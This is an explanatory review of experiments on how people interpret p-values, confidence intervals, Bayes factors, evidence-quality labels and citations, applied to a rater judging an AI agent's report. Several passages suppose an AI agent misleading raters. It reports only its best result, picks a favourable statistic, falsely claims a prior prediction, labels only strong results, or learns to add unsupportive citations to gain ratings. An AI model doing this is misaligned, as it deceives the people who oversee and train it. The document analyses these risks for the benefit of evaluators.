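Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich disputed that all six statements are false, replying that most are acceptable under other common meanings of "probability". For instance, "95% confident" could mean that the statement comes from a set of statements of which 95% are true, and that we know nothing else about its accuracy.

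Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, answered that one interval belongs to many sets of intervals, which can contain the true mean at different rates. Suppose ten measurements give a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and we then learn from a reliable source that the measurements vary 1.4 times as much as the whole population does. Among intervals from samples with that same ratio, 99.8% contain the true mean. The theory of confidence intervals gives no reason to prefer either percentage for this interval.

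They also looked for Miller and Ulrich's reading in the answers. Someone who held it would accept the first five statements and reject the sixth, which makes no sense on any reading because the true mean does not change between experiments. Of the 151 participants who were not students, only 7 did this, and 63% accepted the sixth statement. Many answers were also inconsistent. Anyone who accepts the fourth statement, that the mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, must also accept the first, that it has at least a 95% probability of being above 0. Only 51% of the people who accepted the fourth statement accepted the first.

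The inconsistent answers are good evidence that people were confused, whichever side is right about the wording, but it is less clear how much the confusion would harm a rater's judgement. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian analysis, which can properly assign a probability to an interval, sometimes gives numbers close to those of the misreading. This tends to happen when no value was especially likely beforehand. A rater who starts from that assumption could put a 95% probability on the true value lying in the agent's interval of 0.3 to 9.7 points, and be about 98% sure that the method reduces false answers. But a rater who starts with a 50% chance that the method does nothing should end up at most 75% sure that it works, by the limit for a p-value of .037. The two raters differ mostly in how seriously they take the possibility of no effect, and the interval contains no information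 about that.

People also disagree about which values inside an interval are best supported. Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018), in *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, asked 101 students, most of them postgraduates, to pick the shape that best matched their picture of a 95% interval. About a third chose a shape that was flat inside the interval, as though every value in it were equally well supported. In the agent's report, a true difference of 5 points, at the centre of the interval, would make the data nearly seven times as likely as one of 0.3 or 9.7 points, at its ends. In another task, a quarter of the students wrongly made the interval narrower when they wanted more confidence.

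Kalinowski and colleagues then showed 24 of the postgraduates a "cat's eye" display, which is thickest in the middle of the interval and tapers towards the ends. The students' understanding seemed to improve, but they saw the display during a 45-minute interview about their answers, whereas a rater would probably have to learn from the picture alone.

### Replacing p-values with intervals

Confidence intervals prevent some mistakes. Lytsy and colleagues describe studies of Australian university students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, but only 13% did so when they saw a confidence interval. In another experiment, with 66 PhD students, intervals led to fewer errors overall. But to the researchers' surprise, participants who saw intervals more often showed a sharp drop in confidence at the significance threshold.

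Many readers may use an interval only to check whether it includes zero. Coulson and colleagues showed published researchers two studies of the same treatment that had similar results, though only one was statistically significant. Among the researchers who saw intervals, 95% of those who did not mention significance in their answers correctly called the results similar, compared with 40% of those who did mention it. The researchers chose how to read the intervals, so those who did not mention significance may have known more statistics.

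Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, used the same scenario in a survey of 362 psychology students and researchers in China. Of those surveyed, 99% misread at least one statement about p-values and 93% misread at least one about confidence intervals. The scenario, shown to 246 of them, described two studies of a new treatment for insomnia. The first found a benefit of 3.61, with an interval of 0.61 to 6.61 and a p-value of .02. The second found a benefit of 2.23, with an interval of −1.41 to 5.87 and a p-value of .22. Each of the 246 saw the results in one of four formats.

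| Share who agreed that | Intervals, chart | Intervals, text | Significance test, chart | Significance test, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the results are broadly consistent | 34% | 32% | 17% | 20% |
| the evidence conflicts | 35% | 48% | 56% | 49% |
| there is reasonable evidence that the new treatment is better | 43% | 48% | 42% | 29% |

The two results are compatible, since chance could easily produce the gap of 1.38 between them. Combining them gives a benefit of about 3.05 with a p-value of about .01, so the second study strengthens the case for the treatment even though it is "not significant" on its own. Intervals made people more likely to see the results as consistent, but about two-thirds of those who saw them still did not agree that the results were consistent. The interval chart also seems to have reduced the impression of conflict, while intervals in text made no difference.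 Lyu and colleagues reported only percentages, and just 35 people were shown the significance test as text, so the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance.

If an agent tests its method twice and finds similar effects, but its evidence summary labels one "significant" and the other "not significant", a rater could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the second test failed to confirm the first. Showing both effects on one scale would make their similarity easier to see.

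### Error bars that make effects look larger

Error bars can show how precisely researchers know an average, as a confidence interval does, or how much individual outcomes vary around it, as a prediction interval does. Even readers who can correctly define a confidence interval can't tell from the bars alone which of these is shown. Collecting more data narrows a confidence interval but doesn't reduce how much individual outcomes vary.

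Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested laypeople on this difference in two large online experiments. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder along ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would beat the standard one only 57% of the time. Some participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides, which reached about 1 metre either side of each average. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which reached 30 metres either side.

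The first experiment included 1,743 participants who passed an attention check. People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while people who saw prediction intervals said 67%. That gap is 1.29 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of error bars. People who saw confidence intervals were also willing to pay more for the boulder, an average of 80 Ice Dollars compared with 50 for the other group (a gap of 0.57 standard deviations). Someone who cared only about average winnings would pay 17.5, which is 7% of the prize. Captions that explained both kinds of interval narrowed both gaps but did not remove them. With these captions, the average payments were 72 and 54 Ice Dollars, and the gap in estimated wins was 0.40 standard deviations.

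Readers seem to have taken the narrow bars for the spread of individual slides. If slides varied by only a metre or so, a boulder with a 4-metre advantage would win almost every time. The second experiment, with 1,830 participants, supports this explanation. When participants built a picture of 100 future slides, they placed the averages about right. But those who had seen confidence intervals gave the slides a standard deviation of about 11 metres, and those who had seen prediction intervals gave about 17.5, when the true value was 15.3.

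A wider axis did not solve the problem. When Hofman and colleagues drew the confidence intervals on the same scale as the prediction intervals, people would pay 70 Ice Dollars, down from 88 with the usual scale, but their estimates of how often the boulder would win barely changed. People would pay 52 when shown prediction intervals, and 49 when shown an animation that repeatedly displayed one random slide of each boulder.

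People start out too optimistic, so a display could seem to improve their estimates just by making them more sceptical. The second experiment helps to rule this out, because half of the participants considered a better boulder that would win 76% of the time. Among people who saw prediction intervals or animations, the average estimate for the better boulder was close to the truth and 10 points higher than for the weaker one. Among people who saw confidence intervals, it was only 3 points higher, partly because many answered close to 100% even for the weaker boulder. Prediction intervals and animations therefore helped people tell a small effect from a large one, though their estimates rose by only about half of the true 19-point difference.

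Experts can misread statistical results too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw how precisely an average was estimated, how much individual outcomes varied, or both. Experts who saw only the precision significantly overestimated the effects of treatments. Seeing both made their judgments more accurate and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the research.

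It is probably best for a rater to see both the outcome spread and the confidence interval, because the spread alone cannot show whether a difference is due to luck. In the agent's report, the equivalent of outcome spread is a statement that, out of 100 questions, the old version gives about 20 false answers and the new version about 15. This shows that most questions get no false answer from either version, but the statement would be the same however few questions the agent had tested. The rater therefore also needs the interval, or at least the number of questions tested.

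### Good estimates and good decisions

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested eight chart designs on 622 laypeople. Participants managed an imaginary sports team and saw charts of the points it might score with and without a new player. The charts showed the spread of outcomes as an interval containing 95% of them, a smooth curve, an animation, or a quantile dotplot, in which each of 20 dots stands for a 5% chance. Each type came in two versions, with and without a line marking the average.

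On every trial, participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player than without, then decided whether to pay for the player. The player cost $1 million and the prize for a good enough score was $3.17 million, so paying made sense only if the player raised the chance of winning by more than 1 ÷ 3.17, or about 32 percentage points. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so to break even it needed about an 82% chance with the player, which corresponds to a player who would improve the team's score 74% of the time.

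People underestimated the player's effect with every display. When the displays had no line marking the average, estimates were off by 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with curves, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with intervals. The large error with animations is consistent with the results of Hofman and colleagues, who also found no difference between animations and intervals that show the spread of outcomes.

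People may have used much the same shortcut in both experiments, although the underestimates look like the opposite of the boulder results. Of the 442 participants who described their method clearly, 62% mentioned only the distance between the two distributions, and 8% said they compared that distance with the spread. Every chart had the same axis, so when scores varied little, even a large effect looked like a small gap. Error bars that show only the uncertainty in an average can instead lead readers to overestimate an effect, because they make a small gap look decisive.

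Kale and colleagues found that dotplots were best for estimating the effect, but curves without a line for the average led to some of the least biased decisions about whether to pay for a player. The amount of variation in the scores mattered more than the display. People's decisions were nearly unbiased on average when scores varied little, but when scores varied a lot, people were as likely as not to buy a player whose chance of winning was 9.5 percentage points below break-even. Marking the averages increased this bias by about 2 percentage points. Many people who estimated effects badly still made good decisions, perhaps because they used different shortcuts for the two tasks.

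Testing whether people understand statistics is a poor substitute for testing how well they judge claims. None of the chart experiments asked people to tell real effects from false ones, and most of the questionnaires asked only about definitions. Someone who cannot define a p-value might still notice that a claim is implausible or an experiment badly designed. Researchers have also given laypeople Bayes factors and asked them to predict which findings would replicate, which is closer to what raters do.

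Experts' predictions about replications show that judgement can be much better or worse than questionnaires suggest. In SCORE, a large project on the reliability of research, hundreds of experts correctly predicted the outcomes of 132 replications about three-quarters of the time, The New York Times (2026) reported. How impressive this is depends on how many of the findings replicated, because always predicting the more common outcome would be right at least half the time. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found much worse predictions. On average, cancer researchers gave the original findings a 75% chance of reaching statistical significance again, but none of the five replications with results did. Five is a small number, though, and researchers with stronger publication records made better predictions.

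A rater who interprets a p-value correctly can still be misled if the agent leaves out some results. Suppose the agent tried ten training methods, none of which works, and reported only the one with the lowest p-value. The chance that at least one of the ten would have a p-value of .037 or lower is about 31%, compared with 3.7% for a single method. The rater could not tell this from the p-value, the confidence interval or a chart of the reported result, and would need to know how many methods the agent tried.

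## Whether evidence strength helps laypeople predict replication

Laypeople can predict somewhat better than chance which published findings will replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question will find the effect again. In an experiment published in 2020 by Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, laypeople predicted more accurately when they also saw a Bayes factor and a phrase such as "moderate evidence".

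### Twenty-seven findings, with and without a Bayes factor

The participants were 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. They judged 27 social-science findings from two large replication projects, of which 14 had replicated and 13 had not. One group of 123 saw only a short, plain description of each finding. The other 110 also saw the strength of the original evidence. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) gives the example of a Bayes factor of 4.6 with the words "moderate evidence".

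Hoogeveen and colleagues give a sample item in *Preprint*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. The question was whether comparing yourself with others affects your well-being. People in the original study read about someone liked and respected by all of their social groups, or by none of them, and thought about how they compared with that person. Those who read about the popular person reported lower well-being. For each item, laypeople predicted whether the finding would replicate, yes or no, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most expected this finding to replicate, but it didn't.

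Laypeople predicted whether each of 27 findings would replicate. Those who saw only descriptions of the findings were right 59% of the time (about 16 findings on average), and those who also saw the strength of the evidence were right 67% of the time (about 18). Predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right 52% of the time.

Each group had more than 100 people, so chance differences in who was in each group can't explain a gap this large. It is much less certain that the gap would hold for other findings, because just two findings on which the label moved everyone from the wrong answer to the right one would be nearly enough to produce it.

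Agreement among participants also helped predict replication. Of the ten findings that participants most agreed would replicate, all but the popularity study did. All four that they most agreed would fail did fail. Participants were divided on the other 13, of which five replicated. These figures combine both groups, so they don't show whether the Bayes factor made the agreement more reliable.

### Better discrimination or more scepticism

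Participants were too optimistic about replication. In the Social Science Space interview *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou said that laypeople expected about 75% of the findings to replicate. The Bayes factors could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people more sceptical. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, a signal-detection analysis showed that people beat chance because they could tell apart findings that would and would not replicate, and that their optimism lowered their accuracy.

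A rough calculation suggests that scepticism cannot explain the gain from the Bayes factors either. If people who saw only descriptions predicted that 75% of the findings would replicate, and were right 59% of the time, they must have said yes to about 83% of the findings that replicated and 67% of those that failed. That gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.5. Without their bias towards yes, but with the same d′, they would have been right only about 60% of the time. Reaching 67% takes a d′ of nearly 0.9. The calculation treats the group as a single rater. It also relies on a 75% figure that combines the two groups, but starting from 70% or 80% gives almost the same answer.

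### The description, the number and the words

Everyone in the experiment who saw a Bayes factor also saw a description, so the two accuracy figures do not show how accurately people would have predicted replication from the Bayes factor alone. The obvious comparison is a fixed rule, such as predicting success whenever the original evidence was at least "strong". If that rule were right about 18 of the 27 findings, it would match the people who saw both. If it were right about 20, they would have done better to follow the label alone, and if it were right about 16, they must have gained something by combining the label with the description. Anyone testing such a rule would have to set the cutoff in advance, because with only 27 findings, the best cutoff in hindsight would look more accurate than it is.

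A rule based on statistical strength can fail badly on individual claims. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports new replications of 29 claims, of which 19 succeeded. Most claims with an original p-value below .001 replicated, but at least four of the ten failures also had p-values that low. One failed claim, based on 139 countries, had an original p-value of .0001, which can favour an effect over no effect by as much as 400 to 1. The replication used 150 countries and found almost no effect (p = .83). A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the method may still be flawed, or the pattern may hold only in one set of data.

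The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the words, because participants saw them together. Researchers would have to show some people only the number and others only the words. Each participant judged all 27 findings, so someone who didn't know what a Bayes factor of 4.6 meant could still see whether it was higher or lower than most of the others. A rater with only one claim has nothing to compare it with, and would probably depend more on the words.

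The words for evidence strength come from a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues) uses five categories. Bayes' rule converts a category into the probability that an effect exists, given how likely the effect seemed beforehand.

| Label | Bayes factor | Probability of an effect, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
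|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal | 1 to 3 | 50% to 75% | 20% to 43% |
| Moderate | 3 to 10 | 75% to 91% | 43% to 71% |
| Strong | 10 to 30 | 91% to 97% | 71% to 88% |
| Very strong | 30 to 100 | 97% to 99% | 88% to 96% |
| Extreme | over 100 | over 99% | over 96% |

A surprising claim can therefore still be more likely false than true when there is "moderate evidence" for it. A rater who takes the label as a judgement on the claim itself would miss this. The descriptions may have helped by letting participants judge how plausible each finding was before they considered the evidence.

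The label "anecdotal" could also mislead raters about the kind of evidence collected. The result in the AI agent's report on its new training method has a Bayes factor of 1.35 by one standard calculation, which counts as anecdotal evidence that the method works. A rater might think the agent relied on a few stories, when it tested 1,000 answers.

### Extracts from papers instead of plain descriptions

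Someone had to write the 27 descriptions in language laypeople could follow. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) tried to do without this step in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*. They gave 405 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, extracts from 89 psychology papers. Each extract consisted of the abstract and the account of one experiment, without its results section, so participants saw little of the statistical evidence.

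The laypeople read carefully, correctly reporting the number of participants in the original experiment in 92% of responses. But their average prediction was above 50% for all 89 studies, and only 36 replicated. If an average above 50% counts as a "yes", their accuracy was 40%, while predicting that every study would fail would have scored 60%. Their predictions were too optimistic, and the studies they rated as more likely to replicate did not replicate more often (ρ = −.18, within the range of chance).

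Laypeople overestimated the chance of replication most when they felt they understood a paper best. When they said they had no idea what the main claim was, they gave it a 61% chance of replicating on average, and 52% of those claims did. When they said the claim was clear, they gave it a 74% chance, but only 32% replicated. Clarity was more strongly linked to belief than to failure; the link to failure was weak and, at the level of whole studies, could be due to chance. People could also find an AI's claims more believable when it writes clearly, whether or not the claims are right.

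Wang and colleagues point to explanations for the difference other than plain descriptions. Their 89 studies seem to have been harder to predict. Researchers who forecast the outcomes of that replication project in a survey were right only 58% of the time, compared with 86% and 67% for the two projects that Hoogeveen and colleagues used. The participants also differed, since 54% of those in the Amsterdam experiment were first-year students at the university, who may read psychology better than most people.

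In the COVID-19 project, 88 "beginners" and 98 "experienced" participants, who had more experience of evaluating research, each read a full preprint and estimated the chance that its claim would replicate. They then saw other participants' estimates and reasoning, discussed them and revised their own estimates. The beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced participants 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Always predicting replication would have scored 66%, since 19 of the 29 claims replicated. Neither group's estimates were clearly related to the outcomes. Access to the full statistics, with discussion, therefore gave little or no advantage over always predicting replication.

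One reason may be that people notice only some of the relevant statistics. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues showed laypeople and people with doctorates summaries of invented studies. Both groups had more confidence in studies with about 1,000 participants than in studies with about 10. People with doctorates also had more confidence in replications and in meta-analyses, which combine many studies, but laypeople did not. Because the studies were invented, the experiment could measure trust but not accuracy.

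Sample size is a sensible reason to prefer a study with 1,000 participants to one with 10, but it may be less useful for choosing between ordinary published studies. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* found that effect size predicted whether psychology studies replicated and sample size did not. A Bayes factor depends on both, so it could be a better cue for laypeople than sample size alone.

### Forecasts by researchers and machines

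Researchers usually forecast replications better than these laypeople did, though not always by much. In the 2024 study by Holzmeister and colleagues, 162 social scientists bet on 41 online experiments in a decision market, where the final prices determine which studies researchers will replicate. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the lowest. The forecasters' survey answers before trading correlated with the outcomes almost as strongly as the prices did (r = .48 and .51). Forecasters were no more accurate on topics they said they knew well.

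The SCORE programme collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two forecasting methods on 37 claims that other researchers then tried to replicate. Surveys and betting markets had a median accuracy of 73%, and structured group discussion had 68%. Both had a median AUC of 0.76, which means forecasters would rate a claim that replicated above one that failed about three times in four. About half of the papers that SCORE tested replicated, so these scores probably reflect a real ability to tell the two apart. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates of 76% and 78%, respectively, but these use whichever measure made each method look best.

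In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three early AI systems for SCORE to predict how human experts would rate claims. The systems' predictions modestly matched the general spread of human ratings but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that failed to replicate.

A public competition in 2025 and 2026 produced better results. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores .25. No team beat .25 in the first round. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% in the second round, when teams could train their models on the first round's outcomes.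 The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the probabilities given to claims that replicated still mostly overlapped with those given to claims that didn't.

The third round used claims about health behaviour instead of claims from SCORE. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat .25. Of the fifth of claims that the models rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest fifth. Forecasts like these could help raters, but raters would have to discount the highest scores, because those claims replicated much less often than the models predicted. The round had only 41 claims, so it is hard to say how large the discount should be.

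Combining people with software may help predict replication. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people bet in prediction markets alongside software trained on 402 earlier replications. The people could read each paper, while the software used 41 features, including the statistical evidence. The mixed markets usually did at least as well as software alone, but not in marketing or education. Each of the six fields had only five test claims, and the people came from relevant disciplines, so the experiment doesn't show what laypeople would add.

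### Replication and truth

All these scores depend on what counts as a successful replication. Usually, the new study must find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 criteria to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so the same forecast could be wrong by one criterion and right by another.

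A finding can also replicate without supporting the claim that people draw from it, because repeating a method can repeat its flaws. If the AI agent tested its two models on another 500 questions from the same benchmark, it might find the same drop in false answers, but that would not show how the model behaves in use. Some true effects fail to replicate because the new study is too small or its participants differ in a way that matters.

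The participants in the Amsterdam experiment also had no reason to suspect that anyone had chosen the Bayes factors to persuade them. An AI agent could truthfully report "anecdotal" evidence for or against its training method, depending on which standard calculation it chose. It could also report "moderate" evidence for the method by falsely claiming to have predicted a fall of exactly 5 points. A rater could detect this lie only with a record of what the agent had predicted before the test.

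## Experiments with source labels and citations

A Bayes factor shows how strongly the data support a finding, but not how good the study was. Evidence summaries often include a source-quality label or a citation to indicate this. Most experiments on these labels and citations have measured how much people trust a claim, and far fewer have measured whether people judge it correctly.

### What readers assume when no quality is stated

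Medical reviewers often grade evidence with a system called GRADE, which uses labels such as "high quality" and "low quality". The grade covers problems that a confidence interval leaves out, such as biased data or a poor study design. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials of such labels with 2,140 US adults. Everyone saw a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions described the evidence as high quality and some as low quality, and in the second trial some didn't describe its quality.

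| Average rating in the second trial (1 to 7) | "Low quality" | No label | "High quality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

The "low" label clearly reduced both ratings, while the difference between "high" and no label could be due to chance. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. The averages support a slightly weaker conclusion, since unlabelled evidence scored about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The researchers also suggest that readers may assume unlabelled evidence is of middling quality and react more strongly to a "low" label than to a "high" one.

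Readers who saw no label were probably too trusting in this case. The graphic came from the medical journal *The Lancet*, which had rated the evidence on eye protection "low", so the "high" label was false. Readers who saw "low" also had good reason to think eye protection less effective, even though the percentages were the same, because weak evidence should change their beliefs less. But the trials covered only one claim, so they can't show whether labels help people tell good claims from bad ones.

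Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in three further studies with 6,489 people in the UK, reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. Participants read an estimate of the share of people testing positive for COVID-19 who would die. A "high quality" label again made no clear difference, while a "low quality" label reduced both trust and willingness to base decisions on the figure. Saying that the quality was uncertain lowered both about as much as saying it was low. Adding a reason, such as a lack of data or disagreement between experts, made no difference.

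These results give anyone who wants to be believed a reason to leave the label off weak evidence. If an AI agent labelled only its best results, raters would probably trust the unlabelled ones nearly as much. A warning on weak evidence is likely to affect raters more than a positive label on strong evidence.

### Explaining what a preprint is

A preprint is a paper that researchers put online before peer review, the process in which other scientists check a paper for a journal. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) looked at 200 recent preprints in psychology and social science. Only 27.5% stated that they were preprints, 15.5% mentioned that they had not yet been peer reviewed, and none explained that peer review is a form of quality control.

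Wingen and colleagues then asked 204 people in Germany and 466 in the United States to rate the credibility of five research findings. Half the participants in each country were told that the findings came from preprints, and half that they came from peer-reviewed articles, with no further explanation. In both countries, preprints scored 0.15 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the researchers describe the two as equally credible to nonscientists. The difference could be real, since it appeared in both samples, but it is too small to matter much.

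With a paragraph explaining preprints and peer review, the gap grew to 0.48 points among 113 German students. The last study, with 727 Americans, used a shorter explanation that would fit on the front of a paper:

| What participants read about the findings | Average credibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed articles | 4.65 |
| Preprints, "not peer reviewed" | 4.42 |
| Preprints, with an explanation from the authors | 4.39 |
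| Preprints, with an explanation from nobody in particular | 4.31 |

The three preprint groups did not differ reliably, so the words "not peer reviewed" may account for most of the effect. The explanation did lower people's estimates of how strictly the research had been checked.

Real raters would probably respond less than these participants did. In the American study without an explanation, 277 of the 753 people recruited failed a question about how the findings had been published, even after a second chance to read the text. The researchers excluded them, but a company cannot exclude every rater who skims. Labels may also have the least effect on the raters who know least. The explanation had a larger effect on people who said they knew how scientific publishing works, and the evidence labels in the first eye-protection trial had a larger effect on people who were good with numbers.

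Many people do not know what "preprint" means. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,700 definitions from Americans who had just read a news story about a preprint. Only 9.7% of the general public and 27.8% of students mentioned that a preprint has not been peer reviewed, has not appeared in a journal, or is publicly available. Some people confused the word with "reprint". Others thought it meant that experts had already confirmed the research, and one student trusted the article more for that reason. Putting a definition in the story helped students define the word but made no difference for the general public.

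This does not necessarily contradict Wingen and colleagues. They excluded people who failed comprehension questions, and they asked for a credibility rating, which is easier to give than a definition. Someone could rate a finding as less credible after reading a warning and still be unable to define a preprint.

### When a label makes ratings more accurate

The preprint explanation made people more sceptical, but it could not have made them more accurate about these findings, because all five came from the journals *Nature* and *Science* and the experimenters labelled them preprints or peer-reviewed articles at random. Like any cue, a warning label can improve accuracy only if it correlates with whether claims are correct and raters understand it.

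Suppose 60 of an AI's 100 claims are correct, and a "low-quality evidence" label appears beside 12 of the correct claims and 24 of the 40 incorrect ones. A rater who rejects the labelled claims and accepts the rest judges 72 claims correctly, compared with 60 for a rater who accepts everything. A rater who mistakes the label for a mark of approval and accepts only the labelled claims judges 28 correctly.

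If the label instead appears beside 40% of the claims of each kind (24 correct and 16 incorrect), the rater who rejects labelled claims is right only 52 times. This rater would do better to ignore the label, despite fully understanding it.

It is unclear how well the label "preprint" predicts a claim's reliability. Among the claims from COVID-19 preprints, 66% replicated, compared with 52% of the published findings in Hoogeveen and colleagues' experiment. The two sets covered different topics, so the comparison doesn't show that preprints are more reliable, but it gives little reason to treat the label as a strong warning. Peer reviewers do catch some errors, and Wingen and colleagues cite evidence that reviewed papers report their methods and results better.

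A label that applies to every claim doesn't help evaluators choose between them. For example, "AI-written report, no independent replication" would apply to everything the AI agent produced until somebody repeated its tests. Labels would differ between claims if they showed which results another team had reproduced.

"AI-generated" is another label that fits every claim an AI makes. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed the same search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, telling some that AI had written them and others that they were ordinary search results. People trusted the answers less when they thought AI had written them. Since the text was identical, the label changed response bias without improving discrimination.

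### Citations and trust in AI answers

Unlike a label, a citation lets the rater check the claim against a source. A rater who doesn't follow the citation sees only that a source exists, which is a weak cue if an AI can attach a link to any claim.

Li and Aral also randomly added reference links to some of the AI answers. People trusted the answers with links more and were more willing to share them with a friend. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise wrong. It was larger among people with less education. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not whether links helped anyone spot a false answer.

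Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. The "valid" citations were the top results from entering the chatbot's answer into a search engine. These pages were relevant, but the chatbot had not used them, and nobody checked that they supported the answer. The "random" citations were links found for other people's questions.

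Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so trust was about as high with one citation as with five. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, but their regression gives weak support for this. It estimates that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, which is only about 0.13 points more than no citations. The ratings vary enough that a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

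The two experiments had different results on whether people notice bad citations. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study had a better chance of noticing, because they could see a link's address by hovering over its number, and an address from someone else's question would often look out of place. However, they hovered over links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and more than half of the participants never did so. Participants shown five citations were more likely to hover at least once (59 of 101) than those shown one (24 of 96).

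People who looked at a citation's address tended to trust the answer less. This may be because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of checking. People trusted answers with random citations they had checked about as much as answers with no citations. But finding an irrelevant link did not noticeably reduce their trust in the chatbot's later answers. An AI that occasionally cites something irrelevant might therefore lose little trust, even among users who check.

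Neither experiment checked whether people's judgements were correct. Their results are still concerning where developers use ratings or [public votes on AI answers] to decide which answers are better, because an AI could learn to add links that don't support its claims.

### Accuracy with sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately 308 US adults answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each question correctly. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time, before giving their own. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

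The average in the table below weights right and wrong AI answers equally, and d′ again measures discrimination.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

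Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a useful cue should. Over-reliance, measured as agreement with wrong answers, fell from 78.2% to 68.2%.

The improvement started from a very low level. Without sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. With sources, people agreed with Theta only slightly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They scored 52.6% with sources, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always copying Theta, and that difference could be due to chance.

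The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, adding an explanation to the sources would raise overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, although people would still catch fewer of its mistakes.

When Theta was wrong, people's satisfaction with its justification was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated how well it had justified its answer at 5.51 out of 7 with an explanation alone and 3.90 with sources alone, but they were right nearly twice as often with the sources. In these cases, sources also increased people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

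Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had sources. People opened a source in 26% of the cases where they could. The rate was 64% in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Those people may have checked more because a researcher was watching, so laboratory studies could overstate how much ordinary raters check.

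| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| Had sources but opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |

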